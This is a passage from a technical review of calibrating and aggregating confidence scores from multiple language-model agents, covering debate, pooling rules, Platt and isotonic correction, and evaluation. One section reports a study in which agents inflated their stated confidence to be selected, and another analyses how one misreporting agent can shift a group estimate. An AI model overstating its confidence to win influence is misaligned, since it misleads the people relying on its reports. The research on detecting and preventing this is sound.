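Weak baselines and corrections fitted on labelled questions account for much of the reported benefit, but the task matters too. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) ran a more direct test by comparing pairs of models before and after one round of debate, correcting the confidence scores in the same way each time. The table shows Brier scores for confidence based on token probabilities, using whichever model of each pair did better on separate validation questions.

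| Questions | No debate | Always debate | Debate only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.147 |
| VAST (a writer's stance) | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.210 |
| EZStance (a writer's stance) | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.231 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.242 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 0.242 | 0.227 | 0.237 |

Debating every question lowered scores on three datasets and raised them on two. Debating only when the models disagreed raised scores slightly on all five. When two models agree before any contact, each answer is independent evidence for the other, and debating may do nothing except lead one model to abandon a correct answer. But on MMLU, debating every question worked best.

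Elahi and colleagues improve results further by combining answers from before and after the debate. An agent switches to its new answer only if the debate raised the log-odds of its confidence by more than a learned amount. If the two agents then agree, the method adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other agent's log-odds from that agent's. The resulting confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than those from the single agent and both kinds of debate in most of the 30 combinations of model pair and question set.

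Adding log-odds treats the agents' evidence as separate, which makes the result overconfident after a debate. The remedy is to multiply the total by a discount w, fitted on labelled questions:

log-odds of the combined confidence = w × (log-odds of c₁ + log-odds of c₂)

Suppose two agents agree, each with a confidence of 0.8. The combined confidence is 0.94 with w = 1, 0.87 with w = 0.7, and 0.80 with w = 0.5, where the formula becomes the log-odds mean. The discount is the same for every question, so it corrects calibration without changing how the answers rank.

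All these checks need the agents' original answers, so the record sheet should keep both each agent's number from before the discussion and its final one. If the mean moves a lot, someone can check whether the agents changed their answers because of a new fact or only because of a persuasive argument.

### How far one agent can move the result

An agent may also report a number that differs from its actual estimate because of its instructions, its rewards or tampering by an outsider. In a plain mean of probabilities from n agents, one such agent can shift the result by at most 1/n. With five agents that is 20 percentage points, which is still enough to move many claims past a threshold.

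When estimates are unbounded, one agent can shift their mean by any amount, and if it has the other agents' answers, it can set the mean to an exact value. Suppose four honest agents estimate a quantity at 90, 98, 104 and 110. A fifth can make the mean 150 by answering 348. The median of the five stays between 98 and 104 whatever the fifth agent answers, and a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest estimates stays between 97.3 and 104.

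The median also removes a motive for exaggerating. An agent that wants the group's estimate to be close to its own can pull a mean in that direction by reporting a more extreme number. This doesn't work on a median, because the median depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

For probabilities, the median isn't always the safer choice. The table shows the range of results a fifth agent can produce by answering anything from 0 to 1. The log-odds mean limits each answer to between 0.005 and 0.995.

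| Rule | Honest answers 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Honest answers 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.15 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.74 |

If the honest agents roughly agree, one false answer has little effect on the median or the trimmed mean. If four honest agents split evenly into two groups, the fifth agent's answer determines the median, and the plain mean is the most stable of the three.

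Someone who controls one model and can submit three of the five answers controls both the median and the trimmed mean.

These limits apply only to answers the agents give before they talk. In a discussion, a false number can also change the honest agents' answers, and the chain results show how readily agents copy. Adopting the most confident agent's answer, as ConfMAD does at the end of a debate, offers even less protection, because the system would always adopt the answer of an agent that always claimed the highest confidence.

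### When confidence earns influence

Many systems use confidence scores to decide which agents' work to pass on. An agent that benefits from being selected therefore has a reason to overstate its confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested this with six agents on 200 web-search tasks. The agents ran on two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the system selected the two agents with the highest scores.

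Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's confidence in its contribution, then asked for it again under different payoff rules while keeping the contribution the same. When the prompt rewarded being selected, confidence scores were 0.218 higher than under a neutral prompt, and 95.8% of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating did so. Adding a reward for a low Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the selection cutoff.

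An accuracy reward alone fails because small exaggerations cost so little. Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 0.60 chance of being right and needs a score above 0.70 to be selected. Reporting 0.71 raises its expected squared error by only 0.11², or 0.012. If selection is worth 0.05 on the same scale, lying pays. In general, exaggerating by d pays if

benefit of selection > weight of the accuracy reward × d²

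As d approaches zero, the penalty does too, but the benefit of being selected stays the same. So some agents close enough to the cutoff still gain by lying, however large the accuracy reward is.

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, has four parts:

1. It subtracts the benefit of selection from the agent's reward.
2. It charges the agent for the value that the other agents lose because of its selection, judged by their reported scores.
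3. It checks a random sample of contributions, including unselected ones, and credits selected agents whose contributions prove right.
4. It adds an accuracy reward based on the squared error of the score, also using the random checks.

If the system checks only one contribution in ten, it multiplies each checked result by ten, so the expected reward stays the same. With the first three parts, an agent's expected reward depends on the total value of the selection, judged by its own belief and the others' reports. An honest score leads the system to choose the selection with the highest total. The accuracy reward then makes the agent's true belief its single best report, because any other number has a higher expected squared error.

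In a test where a tool showed agents the expected reward for each possible score, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the accuracy reward alone and 0.8% under the full mechanism. A simpler version with only the first and last parts did nearly as well, at 2.1%, and produced the intended selection more often (92.5% of cases, against 85.5% for the full mechanism). The full mechanism did better when the agents' reward calculations contained errors. In simulations with moderate errors, 11.2% of reports changed the selection under the full mechanism and 18.6% under the simpler version.

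The guarantee requires the system to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. When this value was off by 5%, the full mechanism produced the intended selection 46.5% of the time, and the simpler version did so about 15% of the time. The proof also doesn't cover agents that collude or choose their answers strategically. Where possible, leaving selection out of the agents' prompts and rewards is easier.

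Honest scores can still be inaccurate. The agents' original scores in this test had a Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Collaborative Calibration improved it to 0.198, but the system then selected worse contributions. It also ranked the relevant documents lower, and its score for that ranking, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.453 to 0.364.

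## Correcting and checking the average with labelled questions

Suppose a group of agents gives each of 100 claims a mean probability of 0.75, and 84 of the claims turn out to be true. The group was underconfident, so its future means of 0.75 should go up to about 0.84. If only 63 of the claims had been true, those means should go down to about 0.63. The agents' answers are the same in both cases, so choosing the right correction requires questions with known answers.

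### Fitting and freezing the correction

The standard correction is Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of the mean p̄ with two numbers, a and b:

p′ = σ(a + b × logit(p̄))

Here logit(p̄) is the log-odds of the mean, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds back to a probability. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled questions at random into a fitting part and a test part, for example 200 questions each.
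2. Collect the agents' probabilities for every question and average them with the rule that will be used later.
3. On the fitting part, find the a and b that give the lowest mean log score. This is a logistic regression with logit(p̄) as its only input, so any statistics program can do it.
4. Freeze a and b, along with the models, the prompt, the averaging rule and the limits for answers of 0 and 1.
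5. Apply the frozen correction to the test part and score the result once.

Anyone who changes the correction after seeing the test scores needs new test questions.

The split has to keep all the data about a question in the same part. In a forecasting study, Murphy corrected each forecast with a fit to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same event made on other dates. Murphy warns that the results may look better than they would on new questions, because those forecasts share an outcome. For forecasts, fitting on earlier questions and testing on later ones is stricter than using a random split.

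With few labelled questions, the two halves can swap roles. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits the correction on each half and applies it to the other, so no prediction affects its own correction. The Brier scores of four models without special training for the task fell by 0.077 to 0.102, while their ranking of the cases hardly changed. Those models could tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones much better than their raw probabilities suggested. The scores of three models trained for the task fell by only 0.001 to 0.007.

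Small fitting sets give unreliable values of b. Suppose the means are already calibrated, so the right values are a = 0 and b = 1. Suppose also that about two thirds of the means lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Chance then typically moves the fitted b by about 0.26 in either direction with 100 fitting questions, and by about 0.13 with 400. A fitted b of 1.2 from 100 questions is therefore no evidence of underconfidence.

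### What the two numbers do

Changing the intercept a moves all the probabilities in the same direction, which corrects a lean toward "yes" or "no". The slope b spreads the probabilities out or pulls them together. With a = 0, the correction raises the odds to the power b. A mean of 0.75 has odds of 3:1. With b = 1.5, the odds become 3^1.5, or 5.2:1, a probability of 0.84. With b = 0.5, they become 1.73:1, a probability of 0.63.

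| Mean | a = 0, b = 1.5 | a = 0, b = 0.5 | a = −0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Extremizing is the case where a = 0 and b is above 1. A slope between 0 and 1 does the opposite and is sometimes called anti-extremizing.

With a = 0, the correction is centred on 0.5, although the right centre is the base rate. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, take a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Extremizing with a = 0 and b = 1.5 would lower it to 22%, although the forecasters have evidence for rain. To centre the correction on the base rate, set

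a = (1 − b) × logit(base rate)

For a base rate of 0.2 and b = 1.5, a is 0.69, and the 30% becomes 36%. Fitting a and b together estimates the centre from the labelled questions.

When a isn't zero, correcting a claim and its negation separately gives probabilities that don't add up to 1. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, a mean of 0.75 for a claim becomes 0.65, and a mean of 0.25 for its negation becomes 0.17. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, point out that the negation's corrected probability is 1 minus the claim's, which is 0.35 in this example.

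### When to extremize

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average of human forecasts is often too cautious. One reason is that probabilities are bounded. If the best possible forecast is 0.99, random error can raise a forecast by at most 0.01 but can lower it a lot, so errors pull the mean toward 0.5, though they don't affect the median in the same way. The other reason affects the median too. Forecasters who know that they lack information are less confident, but a group whose members know different things has more information than any one of them.

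Baron and colleagues found the best slope for forecasts of about 80 international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They split the forecasters by how much expertise they claimed on each question.

| Forecasters | Average | Best b | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
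| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Means need more extremizing than medians, and less expert forecasters need more than experts, which fits both reasons. But the scores in the last column come from the same questions as the slopes, so they overstate how well the correction works. The slopes are also less certain than the published error figures of 0.03 to 0.09 make them look. Those figures are standard deviations of the slope when one question at a time is left out, which hardly changes the data. The usual formula for converting them to standard errors multiplies them by about nine here, which gives roughly 0.3 to 0.8. All four slopes are still clearly above 1, but the difference between experts and others could be chance.

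Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fit a single parameter to log-odds forecasts from over 1,300 experts. They say that using only one parameter protects against overfitting, which makes this version attractive when labelled questions are scarce and about half the claims are true.

A slope below 1 is right when the agents are overconfident or mostly repeat the same evidence. Baron and colleagues later found such cases among human forecasts. In the published version of Lichtendahl and colleagues' paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. This happened much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. A single slope can't adjust for this because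 it is the same for every question.

A borrowed slope has given mixed results with language models. Alur and colleagues found that multiplying log-odds by √3 improved the average of ten runs of the forecasting system they tested. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same multiplier to another system's average forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts for an event and its negation should add up to 1, and the squared error on this check rose by 61%. For example, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.10 before extremizing and 1.17 after it.

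For repeated calls to one overconfident model, b is likely to be below 1, while agents that search separately may need a b above 1. Both are starting guesses that the fitted value should replace.

### Why correcting each agent first isn't enough

Another approach is to calibrate each agent separately and then average their probabilities. The average still needs its own correction, because averaging calibrated probabilities that differ gives an underconfident result.

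Researchers found this problem in neural networks before language-model agents existed. Wu and Gales averaged the predictions of networks that sorted photographs into 100 categories. They used temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by one number, the temperature. For two categories, this is the same as setting a = 0 and b = 1/temperature. Even when each network had its best temperature, the average was underconfident for all three types of network they tested. The average also needed a lower temperature than its members did, which makes the probabilities more extreme. The next table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the averages, in percentage points.

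| Type of network | No correction | Members corrected, then averaged | Averaged, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.55 | 3.24 | 2.19 |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.54 | 2.08 | 1.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.22 | 1.88 | 1.82 |

Correcting the average worked best in every row, although only the difference for LeNet is larger than the margins of error.

Rahaman and Thiery call this order "Pool-Then-Calibrate". They found that it could halve the ECE of uncorrected averages when training sets were small. They fitted only one temperature, because corrections with more parameters offered no clear advantage and overfitted the very small sets of labelled images.

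Correcting each agent's scores before averaging can still help when the agents differ greatly, for example if one leans toward "yes" and another toward "no". DirEAG does this for its five prompts and then corrects the combined score. Doing both with five agents means fitting 12 numbers (a and b for each agent, plus another pair for the combined score), which takes many more labelled questions than fitting two.

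### Isotonic correction

Platt scaling assumes the miscalibration follows one smooth curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher mean never gets a lower corrected probability. It sorts the fitting questions by their mean, then merges neighbouring questions where the outcomes are out of order, until the share of true claims never falls from one group to the next.

Suppose six claims have means of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the first and third are false. The claim at 0.3 is true and the one at 0.5 is false, so the method merges them and gives both 0.5. The corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. With so few questions, the method raises a mean of 0.6 to 1, which treats the claim as certain.

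With thousands of questions, isotonic regression and Platt scaling can be almost equally accurate. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) corrected outside forecasts, with no input from language models, on 4,974 questions in time order. The Brier score was 0.07556 with isotonic regression and 0.07573 with Platt scaling. On the much smaller set that Alur and colleagues used, isotonic regression was less accurate than Platt scaling.

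Isotonic regression also gives many different means the same corrected value. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested it on eleven small models and two sets of questions. It reduced the average number of different confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept all the levels. Isotonic regression therefore leaves few thresholds for deciding which answers to pass to a person.

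The same study shows why a correction needs the shift a. Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.687 on school science questions, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262. Far fewer than half of the model's answers were right, but dividing log-odds by a positive number can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling, which includes the shift, reduced the ECE to 0.030. The smallest models' scores had an AUROC near 0.5, so even a well-calibrated score from one of them gives little information beyond the model's overall accuracy.

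### Calib-n, a trained calibrator for several models

A correction that uses only the mean has to treat all claims with the same mean alike. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, train a small language model, BERT, to use the text as well. Their system, Calib-n, works in four steps:

1. Several language models answer each training question.
2. A separate judge model compares every answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong.
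3. BERT reads the question paired with each of the answers, which lets it detect disagreement.
4. It outputs one probability per answer, and training moves these probabilities toward the judge's marks.

The output is a confidence score for each model's answer, so a group still needs a rule for choosing one answer. Calib-1 is the same system with answers from only one model. Some versions train with focal loss, which gives more weight to answers where BERT's current estimate is badly wrong.

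Xia and colleagues tested 12 models on four sets of factual questions. The table shows results for Gemma 2 27B on one set, Natural Questions, when prompted for its confidence. The last column shows how well the confidence scores rank the answers, using a different measure from AUROC. Higher values are better.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.685 |
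| Token probabilities with Platt scaling | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.690 |
| Calib-1 | 0.066 | 0.220 | 0.596 |
| Calib-1, focal loss | 0.038 | 0.215 | 0.597 |
| Calib-n | 0.069 | 0.212 | 0.648 |
| Calib-n with Platt scaling | 0.202 | 0.255 | 0.637 |

Both trained systems were far better calibrated than the model's own confidence, but here they ranked answers less well. When the prompts included worked examples, both systems ranked answers better than token probabilities did. No method won everywhere, but Calib-1 with focal loss had the most wins over all the tests, so the other models' answers weren't essential to the improvement.

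The comparison leaves out stated confidence with Platt scaling, an obvious alternative. The study's version of Platt scaling uses the probability itself instead of its log-odds and minimizes squared error. These choices may partly explain why the scaling made Calib-n worse.

Calib-n needs far more labelled questions than a two-number correction. Xia and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions from each of three sets and 1,040 from the fourth. They tested it only on other questions from the same set, so the results don't show whether it would work on a new kind of question.

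### When the type of question changes

Suppose half of the fitting questions are about geography and half are about popular myths. Among claims with a mean of 0.9, 95% of the geography claims and 55% of the myth claims are true. The fitted correction lowers 0.9 to about 0.75, which is accurate for the mixture but about 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for myths. If the group later judges only myths, its corrected probabilities will be far too high, even though the correction passed its test.

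*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) addresses this problem by sorting cases into clusters and fitting a separate correction for each, with a fallback for cases outside every cluster. Separate fits need enough labelled questions of every type, so two other studies share information between types. Murphy uses one slope for all nine question sources in ForecastBench and an offset for each source, with a penalty that keeps the offsets near zero. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits one correction to all questions and another to each type, then takes a weighted average of their values of a and b. With n labelled questions of a type, the type's own values get a weight of n/(n + 50), which is 50% at 50 questions and 80% at 200.

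If the share of true claims changes but the agents' evidence is as informative as before, it is enough to add the log-odds of the new base rate minus the log-odds of the old one to a. Suppose half the claims used for fitting were true and only 10% of the new ones are. The difference is −2.2, so a corrected probability of 0.75 becomes 0.25. This doesn't work for myths, because the agents' evidence about them is misleading.

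A new fit is also needed after replacing a model or changing the number of agents, because both change how much the agents disagree and therefore how underconfident their mean is.

### Which comparisons a test needs

A claim that an average is calibrated and useful needs at least four comparisons on the same test questions.

The first comparison is with one agent chosen at random. An uncorrected plain mean can't have a worse Brier score than its members have on average, so beating that average proves little. The single agent should also get its own Platt correction, fitted on the same questions. Otherwise, a gain from the correction could be mistaken for a gain from averaging. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* corrects all seven of its models, trained and untrained, for this reason.

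The best single agent is harder for the average to beat. Choosing that agent by its score on the fitting part, before looking at the test part, avoids crediting it for luck. Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three machine-learning models to predict loan defaults and bad used-car purchases. The best single model had a better log score than the plain mean on both tasks (lower is better), 0.2337 against 0.2347 for loans and 0.2946 against 0.2966 for cars. Only combinations with fitted weights beat the best single model.

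A third comparison is with a baseline that answers every question with the base rate from the fitting part. The group can have a low ECE and still fail to beat this baseline.

The last comparison is between the group and a single agent with the same computing budget. If the group is five models called once each, the single agent could be the best model called five times, or called once with five times as many tokens for reasoning. In Tian and colleagues' test of model judges, ten calls to one model nearly matched the best panel, and without this comparison the panel would have seemed more useful than it was. Models differ in price and length of reply, so it's better to match total cost than the number of calls.

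The report should give the Brier score, ECE and AUROC for every method. Platt scaling with a positive slope b leaves AUROC unchanged, so if AUROC changes, the cause is probably rounding, limits on extreme values or a programming error.

### Margins of error

A difference between two Brier scores also needs a margin of error. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one:

1. Draw questions at random from the test part, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
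2. Take all the agents' answers to each drawn question together.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods' scores.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing individual answers instead makes the interval far too narrow. Ten agents answering 100 questions produce 1,000 answers, but if their errors correlate at 0.9, these are equivalent to only about 110 independent answers by the formula for the effective number of agents. The interval would then be about a third of its proper width. Related questions should be drawn together as a group. For example, Alur and colleagues used market questions with five dates per market, so whole markets should be drawn.

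Confirming a small gain takes many labelled questions. If the difference between two methods' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, a test with 200 questions has a margin of error of about ±0.014. That is too wide to confirm an improvement of 0.01, and halving it would take 800 questions.

### How much ECE comes from chance

ECE also tends to overstate the error of a perfectly calibrated group, because chance can only push it above zero. Suppose such a group gives 100 claims probabilities near 0.5, and the claims are sorted into ten bins of ten. Each bin should contain five true claims on average, but chance will often produce four or seven. The average distance from five is 1.23 claims, so the expected ECE is about 0.12, although the true calibration error is zero.

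| Claims, in ten equal bins | Expected ECE, probabilities near 0.5 | Expected ECE, probabilities near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A cautious group can therefore have a higher ECE than a confident one even when both are perfectly calibrated. Comparing ECEs computed with different numbers of questions or bins is misleading for the same reason.

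A simulation shows how large the ECE could be by chance if the group's probabilities were correct. It uses those probabilities to draw a random outcome for each claim, calculates the ECE, and repeats this a few thousand times. With 100 claims near 0.5, the simulated ECE reaches 0.18 about one time in 20, so an observed ECE of 0.15 would be weak evidence of miscalibration and 0.25 would be strong evidence.

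Guthrie and Franck offer a check that doesn't need bins. It asks how much better the fitted a and b explain the outcomes than a = 0 and b = 1, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, their formula simplifies to

probability that the forecasts are calibrated ≈ n / (n + e^G)

Here n is the number of questions and G is the total improvement in log score from the fitted correction. With 100 questions, the probability of calibration is 0.93 if G is 2 and 0.20 if G is 6. A high value can also mean that there is too little data to detect a problem. Guthrie and Franck stretched a set of hockey forecasts from a range of 26–78% to 10–91%, and the probability of calibration was still 0.95.

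### Common symptoms and remedies

| Symptom on labelled questions | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims near 0.9 are true less often than that, and claims near 0.1 more often | Overconfidence that the agents share | Fit a and b; expect b below 1 |
| Claims near 0.7 are true more often than that, and claims near 0.3 less often | Agents with separate evidence, whose mean is too cautious | Fit a and b; expect b above 1 |
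| Probabilities are too high at every level | Agents lean toward "yes" | Fit a and b; expect a below 0 |
| ECE is low, but the Brier score only matches the base rate's | The means don't separate true claims from false ones | Add evidence or different agents; recalibration can't help |
| The fitted b is negative | Reversed labels, misread replies, or agents that are usually wrong | Check the labels and the record sheet before using the average |
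| The correction works on the fitting part but not on the test part | Too few questions for so flexible a correction | Use Platt scaling, or label more questions |
| The test went well, but new results are poor | A different type of question, or a changed model or prompt | Label new questions and fit again |
| ECE changes a lot with the number of bins | Too few questions per bin | Simulate the ECE that chance would produce |
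| The group beats one call but not several calls to the same agent | The gain comes from extra computation | Use the cheaper option |
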